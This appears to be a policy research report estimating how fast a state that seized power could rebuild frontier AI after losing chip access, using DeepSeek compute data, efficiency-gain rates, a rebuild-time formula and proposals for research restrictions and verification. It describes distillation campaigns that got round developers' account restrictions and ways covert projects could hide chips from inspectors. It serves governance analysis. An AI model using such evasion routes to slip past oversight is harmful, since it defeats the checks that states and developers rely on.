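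|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 830 |
| V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,200 |

V4-Flash shows how much efficiency can still improve at a modest scale. It took about a quarter less pretraining compute than V3, yet in DeepSeek's own tests its base version beat that of V3.2, an improved descendant of V3, on most benchmarks. With long reasoning, it roughly matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, two leading closed models, on reasoning tests. It did worse than V4-Pro on knowledge tests and on the hardest tasks that require many steps of action. A state with little compute could therefore probably regain strong reasoning sooner than broad knowledge.

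The table covers only pretraining, but post-training has grown relative to it. Post-training took 0.2% as many chip-hours as pretraining for V3, and R1's additional training took about 5.5% as many. For V3.2, DeepSeek reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. An analyst who bases C₀ on a recent model should add at least 10% for post-training, and possibly much more.

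DeepSeek cites a lack of compute as a reason for its remaining weaknesses. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the gap between closed and open models seemed to be widening and lists too little compute for post-training among the causes. It also attributes V3.2's narrower knowledge to fewer total training FLOP and announces plans to use more in pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V4-Pro with three times V3's compute, but estimated that the model was still about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. Efficiency gains kept DeepSeek close to the frontier, but staying there also required far more compute.

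### The move to Huawei chips

DeepSeek is now trying to depend less on Nvidia, and this will be a better test of weaker chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that the company "cannot buy the compute it needs" and expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, chief executive Liang Wenfeng told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority.

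Inference already works on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash for its users. In September, it had released Ascend versions of several of its basic software tools. A state with Ascend chips could use this software without having to redevelop it.

*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, June 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training, which is far more complex. The main exception so far is post-training. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) describes a Shenzhen government announcement that the team had post-trained V4-Pro on a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The team adjusted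 all the model's parameters, which is much more demanding than training a small addition to it. A technical paper, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), covers post-training of the V4 models on Ascend hardware.

This shows that Ascend chips have enough memory and fast enough links to train a very large model, but not that they can supply the compute for pretraining. Even if each of the 1,000 chips had matched an H100 at 40% utilisation, pretraining V4-Pro on them would have taken almost ten months. The first full test may come in 2027, when DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next main model on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

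Until there are results from such a run, an analyst could assume 20% utilisation for Ascend chips, half the figure used for H100s. A state would then need about 6,500 H100-equivalents to repeat V4-Pro's pretraining in three months. That is about 8% of the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, so a state with access to a similar site could still train a model of this size even with a large loss of efficiency.

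## Whether a cut-off state would keep receiving efficiency gains

The rates of 3, 10 and 30 per year assume access to other developers' papers, models and staff. A government that seized power illegitimately might lose much of this access, because skilled employees could flee and foreign companies could refuse to deal with it. Nobody has measured efficiency gains in a country cut off in this way, so an analyst has to look at how each of these channels works today and infer what would survive.

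### Papers and open-weight models

Published methods are the hardest source of efficiency gains to cut off, since anyone with an internet connection can read them. Chinese developers still depend on foreign research, although US rules limit the chips they can buy. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traces 17 published innovations behind the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3. Eleven came from outside China, and DeepSeek developed five. A new government could probably keep reading such papers under any sanctions.

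Papers leave out some of what makes developers efficient. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It separates the effects of training compute, progress shared by all developers, and the lasting advantages of particular developers. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold per year. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

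A state limited to public knowledge would therefore probably get efficiency gains at a rate closer to 3 than to 10. It might also copy part of the private advantage, because Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and training on stronger models' outputs as part of the "secret sauce". Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as a good example of what synthetic data can do.

The state would also get new open-weight models as long as developers somewhere kept releasing them, since sanctions can hardly stop people from sharing files. These models trail closed ones by some months, which delays the gains but does not lower their yearly rate. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a particular purpose through further training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining.

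### Distillation from stronger models

Distilling a closed model requires access to it, which the developer can refuse, but refusal has been hard to enforce. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, despite regional restrictions.

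NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses three more companies of distilling US models through resellers that hide customer details, a grey market of proxies and shared premium subscriptions. When a US developer blocks one route, the companies' software switches to another. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, though Epoch AI cautions that it is not the only reason Chinese models keep up. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated distillation as China tries to offset the limits on chips.

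Some of these routes would probably survive a seizure. Foreign developers could close every account they traced to the state, but a purchase through a reseller in a third country may look like ordinary business. Developers may be able to stop direct distillation attempts, but the purchase of other people's conversations with a model is harder to block (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

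The state could also avoid foreign companies by using an open-weight model as the teacher. The US agencies estimate that the Chinese campaigns involved billions of tokens. At a tenth of the throughput that SemiAnalysis measured for Kimi K3, eight B300 chips could generate five billion tokens in about 12 days. Training a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters on this text would take about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, which one H100 could do in roughly a month. The state would first need a capable model to train further, but it could download that as well.

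### Staff and the records they leave behind

Staff are the channel that a seizure would threaten most, and the number who matter is small. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts 199 authors on the DeepSeek-V3 report and 168 contributors to Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot AI model. It estimates that the top AI companies together employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. If a hundred key people left, a national programme might be unable to develop new methods, but the remaining engineers could still follow published ones.

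A government could try to keep its experts by paying or threatening them. Scher and colleagues cite Project Overcast, in which the United States employed German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as a precedent for directing researchers' work by paying them well.

Experts who fled would also leave material behind. Scher (2026) observes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, which often creates a paper trail. A government that seized a developer's offices might find training code, datasets and notes on failed experiments, and so gain unpublished methods.

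Receiving efficiency gains would not ensure that a cut-off state used them well. Mertens and colleagues found large differences even between models from the same developer. Models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after allowing for release date. A depleted team could easily end up near the bottom of that range.

### Research with few chips

If nothing new arrived from outside, the state would have to improve its methods itself, and its researchers would need compute to test ideas. Barnett estimated how much compute past innovations took, looking at 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models on which their developers built. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are leading open models with detailed technical reports. Barnett selected innovations by whether the developers had used them rather than by how often other researchers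 cite them.

For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper, including those for ablations. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips used. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. At 40% utilisation, a single H100 could repeat them in about 28 hours.

Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of FLOP to develop. Most of these were faster ways to do the same calculation, so nobody had to train a full model to check the result. Some still needed many chips for a short time. One method for spreading training across machines, for example, took the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s to develop.

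The figures in Barnett's appendix show how many of the innovations would have been possible under different limits on total FLOP.

| Maximum FLOP per innovation | Innovations possible (of 36) |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 14 |
| 10²¹ | 18 |
| 10²² | 24 |
| 10²³ | 29 |
| 10²⁴ | 36 |

A cap on hardware gives a similar result. Barnett reports that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. A limit of 100 would have allowed 20 of the 23 whose hardware is known. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

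Together, the 36 innovations took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of V3's pretraining compute. On the earlier assumptions, 500 H100s could do this in three months. The real total was higher because the papers mostly leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. If these raised the total tenfold, the state would need 5,000 H100s for three months, still a modest number for a national programme. The study also leaves out post-training and the unpublished methods of closed developers.

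Testing new ideas takes increasing amounts of compute, however. Among innovations that used a significant number of FLOP, the number used grew 2.5-fold per year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the capacity of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold (1.4 to 2.8). Computing performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold per year, so cheaper chips explain only part of this growth. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at that level may slow progress.

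### Whether progress depends on growing compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the opposing view that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to the growth of compute. Their model is:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. The constant β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve, and λ describes how strongly extra compute speeds up research. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so if experimental compute grows half as fast, algorithmic efficiency does too. If experimental compute stops growing, algorithmic efficiency keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

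Suppose β = 1 and progress starts at a pace of g = 3. With a fixed stock of chips, efficiency then rises by the same amount each year instead of by the same factor. The total gain is about 2.1-fold after one year, 3.2-fold after two and 4.3-fold after three, compared with 3-fold, 9-fold and 27-fold if efficiency tripled every year.

This result assumes that experimental compute limits progress and research labour does not, which Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge is contestable. They tested whether more training compute improves models in a regular way within two model families, which does not test this assumption and provides little evidence about how new algorithms arise. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence on scale-dependent gains gives the slowdown view some independent support. Scher also cites industry researchers who report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large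 ones.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on spending and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 when extra labour can largely make up for missing compute and near 0 when it cannot. Their simpler model gave 2.58. A second model, in which experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, gave about 0. They had only 27 observations and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, so the data cannot establish which estimate is closer to the truth.

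A state with a fixed target may be closer to the first case, since it doesn't need experiments at the size of an ever-growing frontier model. Barnett's findings are also compatible with the slowdown view, because a small stock of chips can be enough to discover something useful but will produce fewer discoveries each year if each one requires more compute. With 1,000 H100s, a state could perform 10²⁴ FLOP per month, enough for one median innovation by Barnett's projection for 2028. If the compute required kept growing at the same rate, one such innovation would take more than six months by 2030. Researchers short of compute would presumably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, as Barnett expects.

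### AI systems that do the research

AI systems could speed up progress by doing research themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures on how much research and development work AI finished while people gave it only broad oversight. The share was 1% in March 2026 and 26% by August. AI systems that are better at research would build better successors, which would speed up the next round of research.

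Whether the process accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, r. Doubling the total research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so after full automation progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. They stress that the evidence is limited and that experiments, data or long training runs could slow progress. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that compute is probably a strong bottleneck, because much past progress may have come from larger training runs.

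Automation could help a state whose experts have fled, but it requires compute, which the state has also lost. Scher writes that most AI research now needs both human experts and compute, but will need only compute once AI systems are capable enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats effective compute as a supply of research labour, so with the same model and methods, a coalition with 100 times as many chips as the state can run 100 times as many AI researchers. The coalition can also run more experiments to test their ideas.

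The advantage in results would be smaller than 100-fold because extra researchers duplicate work and new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A hundredth of that compute would still support tens of thousands, several times the technical staff of all the top companies today. The state could also benefit from faster progress elsewhere if the new methods leaked or appeared in open-weight models. If the coalition kept them secret, the state's compute requirement would fall only as fast as its own research allowed.

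### Choosing a rate for a cut-off state

The right value of g depends mainly on whether the rest of the world keeps publishing. If papers and strong open-weight models keep appearing, the range of 3, 10 and 30 remains reasonable even for a state under heavy sanctions. If only papers reach the state, 3 is a better central value.

If nothing new arrives, 1.5 is a reasonable guess for the yearly gain, with 1 and 2 as the low and high values. In the fixed-stock example, the gain falls to about 1.5 in the second year and 1.3 in the third, and a state with few experts might start from a slower pace. Capable AI researchers could push the rate above 2. These values are judgements, and they apply only to progress after the cut-off, because the state would start with every method and model it had already collected.

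### Restricting research and publication

The compute requirement would stop falling if researchers stopped finding or sharing better methods. A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict both, and would also limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, but the restrictions would also help hardware locks stay useful.

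They argue that a limit on compute alone would lose its effect, because inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters as the compute requirement fell. Single discoveries can also lower the requirement suddenly. By one estimate they cite, the Transformer alone reduced it 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at a threefold yearly rate.

The draft covers research that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or sharply reduce the compute it needs, methods for training across scattered sites, and work on better AI chips. An international body would allow some of this research under monitoring and ban the rest. Member states could not fund, teach, host or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

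Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level. If progress on a logarithmic scale fell in proportion, efficiency gains of 10× per year would drop to between 1.02× and 1.26× per year. The actual fall would probably be smaller because researchers now duplicate some of each other's work.

Restrictions on publication alone would be milder. Scher discusses official review before publication and better protection of companies' methods and data. The Atomic Energy Act is a US precedent, since it makes information about nuclear weapons design secret by default. But algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. Scher expects such measures to delay secret projects at first but not to give lasting assurance.

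Much of the burden of restricting research would fall on open science. Universities produced seven of Barnett's 36 innovations. Researchers in restricted fields would have to submit their plans and results for approval and could no longer share code freely. Training with less compute also benefits universities and small companies, not just states that are rebuilding. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

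The political drawback is a particular problem for a measure meant to protect against seizures of power. Enforcement could include tracking researchers' employment, interviewing them and monitoring their work devices. Scher warns that bad actors could use such mechanisms for political repression, and a government planning to seize power would already have them. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more, and suggest multilateral control and narrowly defined powers as safeguards. Their reply is less convincing when the danger is a government using AI that already exists.

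Verification would also be difficult. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising against secret projects. But about half of the innovations Barnett studied took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Inspectors could review large training runs for unfamiliar methods. This would keep a secret project from scaling up its discoveries on monitored chips, but the project could still use hidden chips.

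In *The Closing Window*, Barnett adds that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states might keep inspectors out of classified programmes. Automated research would make enforcement even harder, because people can copy the AI systems that do it and run small ones on consumer hardware.

A government that had just seized power would be very unlikely to admit inspectors, so the restrictions would affect it mainly by reducing what it could learn from others. They would have to start well before the seizure, because a paper cannot be taken back once it is published.

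## Converting efficiency gains into months of rebuild time

Suppose a state loses its locked chips and then obtains unlocked ones at a steady rate. If algorithms stood still, simple division would give the number of months it needs to gather enough of them:

T₀ = chips needed today / chips obtained per month

While the state gathers chips, however, efficiency gains reduce the number it needs. After t months, the requirement is down to g^(−t/12) of its original size. The state can start training once its t months of supply cover what remains:

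t = T₀ × g^(−t/12)

Because t appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial and error. Take T₀ = 125 months and g = 3. After 24 months the requirement has fallen ninefold, to about 14 months of supply, so the state could have started earlier. After 18 months it still needs 24 months of supply and has only 18. After 20 months it needs 20 months of supply and has 20, so t = 20.

There is also an exact solution. With k = ln(g)/12, the factor g^(−t/12) becomes e^(−kt), and multiplying both sides by k × e^(kt) gives:

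kt × e^(kt) = k × T₀

The Lambert function, W, is made for equations of this form: W(x) is the number w for which w × e^w = x. Therefore:

t = W(k × T₀) / k

rebuild time = t + length of the training run

The run's length is a separate term because a developer normally chooses its methods before the run begins, so improvements that appear during the run come too late to shorten it.

### Slow and fast supply

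Suppose a target needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, about 50 times the pretraining compute of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and the training run lasts four months. At 10²¹ FLOP per chip per month, the state needs 125,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows how many months it must spend gathering chips before it can start the run.

| Chips per month | T₀ (no gains) | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
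| 1,000 | 125 | 36 | 20 | 12 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 12.5 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| 100,000 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the four-month run, the rebuild time at g = 3 is 24 months for a state that obtains 1,000 chips a month and about 11 months for one that obtains 10,000.

Efficiency gains matter most when supply is slow, because they have longer to accumulate. At 1,000 chips a month, a rate of g = 3 shortens the wait from more than ten years to 20 months. At 100,000 chips a month, the state is ready in about a month whatever g is. For the same reason, efficiency gains make controls on supply less effective. Cutting supply tenfold, from 10,000 chips a month to 1,000, makes the wait only three times as long at g = 3, and 2.5 times as long at g = 10.

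Smuggling gives a sense of scale for these supply rates. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Spread evenly over three years, the median is about 18,000 a month. China was a large economy at peace, and a government under heavy sanctions might manage much less. Still, 10,000 a month is a plausible assumption for a big country, and 1,000 a month would imply fairly strict control.

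The formula assumes that the state waits until it has enough chips for a run of exactly four months. The state could finish sooner by starting earlier, training for longer and adding new chips to the run as they arrive. With the best starting date at g = 3, the rebuild time falls from 24 months to 22 at the slow rate and from 10.7 to 9.2 at the fast rate. The formula therefore overstates the delay by roughly a tenth to a sixth, provided the state can add chips to a run in progress.

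### A later seizure

A lock installed today may have to work against a seizure several years from now, and the requirement keeps falling for everyone in the meantime. The next table keeps the target and the supply of 1,000 chips a month fixed and changes only the date of the seizure. In the last column, the state loses access to foreign research when it seizes power, so g drops from 3 to 1.5.

| Years until the seizure | T₀ at the seizure | Months of gathering, g = 3 throughout | Months of gathering, g = 1.5 after the seizure |
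|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 20 | 36 |
| 1 | 42 | 13 | 21 |
| 2 | 14 | 7.2 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

If the seizure comes in three years instead of today, the gathering time at g = 3 falls from 20 months to 3.4 months. The four-month training run then accounts for more than half of the rebuild time, so further efficiency gains can save little unless they also shorten the run.

Cutting the state off from new methods adds 16 months to the rebuild if it seizes power today, but less than three weeks if it seizes power in three years. By then it will already have the efficiency gains that matter. Sanctions on research after a seizure are therefore a useful supplement to locks only while the target still takes a lot of compute to reach.

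A government that plans a seizure also has a reason to wait, because waiting shortens the period in which it has provoked everyone else but cannot yet train its own model. That period lasts 20 months if the government acts now and three months if it acts in three years. Waiting still delays the capability, since the state would have enough chips 39 months from today instead of 20.

### Weak chips and existing stocks

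Chip strength and utilisation both enter the formula through T₀. If chips deliver half as much useful work, T₀ doubles, but t rises by less because the requirement keeps falling during the extra months. The table gives the gathering time in months at g = 3.

| Assumption | 1,000 chips a month | 10,000 chips a month |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 20.0 | 6.7 |
| Utilisation of 20% instead of 40% | 25.1 | 10.0 |
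| Each chip a third as strong as an H100 | 28.2 | 12.2 |
| Both of these | 33.8 | 16.5 |
| Supply rate doubles every year | 16.5 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 unlocked H100s at the start | 16.8 | 6.1 |
| 50,000 unlocked H100s at the start | 8.3 | 3.8 |

A state with weak chips and poor utilisation needs six times as many chips as in the original case, but at the slow supply rate it waits only 14 months longer. The estimate is therefore fairly insensitive to errors in hardware performance. An error in g matters more when supply is slow, where raising g from 1.5 to 30 cuts the wait from 36 months to 9.

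Chip supply may not be steady either. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, find that a US national project could bring forward the growth of AI compute by two years. A government under sanctions could not simply buy chips on that scale, but it might increase supply over time by expanding its own factories or smuggling networks.

A large starting stock shortens the wait more than any other change in the table. With N chips needed today and N₀ already in hand, the condition becomes:

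N₀ + (chips per month × t) = N × g^(−t/12)

If no new chips arrive at all, the solution is:

t = 12 × ln(N / N₀) / ln(g)

A state with 10,000 unlocked chips could then start the run after 28 months at g = 3, 13 months at g = 10 or 75 months at g = 1.5. Even a perfect embargo can therefore only delay a state that keeps a moderate stock of chips and still receives new methods.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives the rule of thumb that a tenfold compute advantage is worth a lead of about one to two years. The fixed-stock formula gives the same range at the low and middle rates for g, with a tenfold gap taking two years to close at g = 3.2 and one year at g = 10.

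Barnett expects that governments which foresee restrictions on AI might stockpile chips before the rules take effect. He adds that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and that states may refuse to let others count the chips in military data centres. An analyst who counts only chips with known owners will therefore overestimate the rebuild time.

### Experiments and failed runs

The original case assumes that the state trains its model successfully on the first attempt and needs no chips for experiments. Real developers run many experiments, and DeepSeek's published training costs exclude them.

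Some of this work adds no time to the rebuild, because it can run on chips that arrive early and would otherwise be idle until the training run begins. If 1,000 chips arrive each month, the idle chips could perform 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 20 months, more than the 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP the training run needs by then. If 10,000 arrive each month, the wait is shorter and the idle chips could perform somewhat less than the run needs.

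If the experiments take ten times as much compute as the run, however, then at g = 3 the state would have to gather chips for 28 months instead of 20 at the slow rate, and for 15.5 months instead of 6.7 at the fast rate. Leaving out experiments is therefore a more serious mistake for a state with a good supply of chips. How much research the state needs depends on how closely it can follow published methods.

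A failed run delays the rebuild by less than the run's full length, because the state can repeat it with better methods and all the chips that have arrived by then. If a four-month run produces nothing usable, the second attempt at g = 3 takes 2.3 months at the slow rate and 1.7 months at the fast rate. Several failures, or one that engineers take months to diagnose, would add more delay.

### Double counting and the wrong rate

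Several inputs overlap, so an analyst can easily count the same effect twice. For example, a supply figure in H100-equivalents already accounts for weaker chips. Dividing it by chip strength again would raise the gathering time in the original case from 20 months to 28.

A similar mistake is to count the same year of gains twice. For a seizure one year from now, an analyst can reduce today's requirement by one year of gains, which gives T₀ = 42 and a gathering time of 13 months. But if the requirement is already for next year, for example because it comes from a forecast, reducing it again would wrongly shorten the gathering time to 7 months.

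Using falling prices to estimate g is another mistake, because the state's chip supply already reflects cheaper hardware. If prices fell tenfold in a year but algorithms accounted for only a threefold gain, an analyst who set g to ten would estimate a rebuild time of 12 months at 1,000 chips a month, instead of 20.

The rate g also has to match the type of model the state is rebuilding. A small specialised model that takes 10²³ FLOP needs 25 H100s for a four-month run. The low value of g for such models is 2, while a g of 30 comes from large general models. If the state could obtain only one chip a month, it would gather chips for 12 months at g = 2 but only 5 months at g = 30. In practice, almost any state could find 25 chips at once, so using the wrong rate would rarely change the conclusion.

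### Growing compute during a pause

Few published models address rebuild time directly, but several estimate how long a state would take to catch up with a rival or recover from a loss of chips. Their estimates differ widely, mostly because the models use different targets and assume that different quantities grow.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that agree to pause frontier AI while one is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes, it advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it learns from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the capability gap each month. With a gap of G₀ and a constant research speed of a, the follower catches up in:

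T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

Diffusion weakens as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy, so the follower has to close the last part mainly through its own slower research. A six-month lag can therefore take 12 months to close.

In the full model, research speeds up as compute grows. Installed compute doubles every six months, including during the pause, and quadrupling the compute used for research doubles research speed. A follower that breaks the agreement on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits until month 12, it needs 8.61 months, and if it waits until month 24, it needs 5.74. The catch-up time falls because the follower has more chips at each later date, while the capability gap stays the same.

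Gan uses these times to find when an agreement stops being worthwhile. The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more monitoring it needs to deter cheating, and at some point monitoring costs more than the country gains from the pause. In the main example, this happens at month 18.9, when the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months. A fixed deadline for detecting violations also becomes inadequate, because ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause but too late for a violation that begins in month 12.

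The starting figure of 12 months is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the diffusion rate to match. The values the countries place on cooperation are also illustrative. The model's own result is the decline from 12 months to 5.74, which depends mainly on how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would stop being worthwhile at month 10.9. Doubling the period of AI development that the model covers, from 18 to 36 months, hardly changes the catch-up times.

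Gan's result resembles the effect of a later seizure, since the available time shrinks in both without any visible change. In the rebuild estimate, it shrinks because the compute requirement falls while chips arrive at a steady rate. The follower in Gan's pause instead multiplies its chips to reach a fixed target. A state could benefit from both if its unlocked stock grew while researchers elsewhere published better methods.

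Locks would slow Gan's clock because a follower could not use chips that other parties had switched off. But a state that broke the locks would gain the use of every locked chip it held, including those installed after the locks came into use. Its rebuild time would then shrink to the length of the run, or less. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), shows a similar effect when a developer pauses while its compute keeps growing. The developer later advances faster than it would have at full speed because it resumes with more chips than it had when it stopped.

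In the model, halving diffusion raises the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity raises it to 13.3. This suggests that protecting methods could matter as much as limiting chips, but the model is calibrated so that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, and nobody has measured the real share. In the model, a follower that had as much compute as the leader and relied only on its own research would close the six-month gap in 4.4 months.

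### Replacing destroyed chips

A July 2026 model estimates how long the United States and China could delay each other's development of superintelligence by attacking data centres. It projects each country's chip stock, treats algorithmic progress as dependent on compute, and compares when a country would reach a target level of effective compute with and without an attack.

In the model, destroying 50–90% of a country's existing compute delayed superintelligence only slightly, because on current trends each year adds more compute than the last. Destroying the factories that make and package chips caused a peak delay almost ten times as long, and worked best early, before the country had installed most of the chips it would need. The delay was longest when attackers also destroyed 90% of new compute every month. Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence was due delayed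 it by more than three years. The modeller suggests one to five years as a general range.

For a rebuilding state, the most useful result is that, in the model, a government could nearly cancel the effect of an attack on both data centres and factories by using the surviving chips only for research. It would take over 90% of them and give them to its leading developer, which would stop serving customers. A rebuild estimate should therefore include unlocked, privately owned chips in the starting stock, because a government that has seized power can seize those too.

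In the model, the country under attack keeps buying chips on its original schedule. Investors might well refuse to fund data centres that an enemy was bombing, which would lengthen the delay. A sanctioned state with no chip industry would also replace its losses more slowly than either of the two powers in the model. Locks on all new chips would have an effect closer to that of the repeated attacks than the single one, and would not involve a war.

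Losing chips can also slow the search for better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues, whose model ties algorithmic progress to experimental compute, estimate the current rate of progress at about 3.5 per year. In their illustrative scenario of slower compute growth, AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. A rebuild estimate with a constant g leaves out the slowdown in algorithmic progress, which is one reason to use a rate of 1.5 for a state that has to do its own research.

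### A hidden project in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an agreement in which the United States and China move their AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the scenario, its team thinks inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach the point where AI rapidly improves itself and gives its owner a decisive advantage.

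That is far longer than any figure in the tables, even though the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in the scenario's branch about a Chinese covert project. At 10²¹ FLOP per chip per month, these could perform the illustration's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in one month.

The state in the illustration wants a capability that others have already reached, so it can use their methods, whereas the covert project has to make new discoveries because it is trying to go beyond anything that exists. The agreement also restricts algorithmic progress in the rest of the world. The two countries improve their permitted models mainly by adding compute, partly because new algorithms, unlike chips, would leak to covert projects.

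One reader of the scenario asked why the project would take more than ten years to do what developers in an open race would do in about one. The scenario's side replied that progress depends heavily on compute. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half are used for AI research, so the covert project has roughly a 200th of the research compute. If the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the project would work at about a 14th of the normal speed and take about 14 years. This estimate ignores any growth in the project's stock and any acceleration from AI researchers, but a delay of more than a decade is at least consistent with a common assumption.

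The estimate is therefore little reassurance about a government that wants to use existing AI for surveillance or repression, because the hidden chips in Plan A would be more than enough for that from the first day. Astral Codex Ten adds that the agreement should achieve its aims before training needs so little compute that it can be hidden in small facilities.

### Breakout time

The models described so far start with a stock of chips and calculate a delay. A proposal from September 2026 starts with the delay and works out what limits on chips and model capability would produce it. It borrows the idea of breakout time from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. Under an AI pause, governments would set the limits so that a skilled, well-funded team would still need a chosen amount of time to reach dangerous capabilities.

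The proposal recommends an estimated breakout time of two to three years. Because any estimate is very uncertain, this margin is meant to provide confidence that the true figure is at least one year, which would give slow institutions time to react. AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment because each advance helps researchers make the next one. A model 80% of the way to a dangerous capability may be harmless in itself, but the remaining 20% may take little time.

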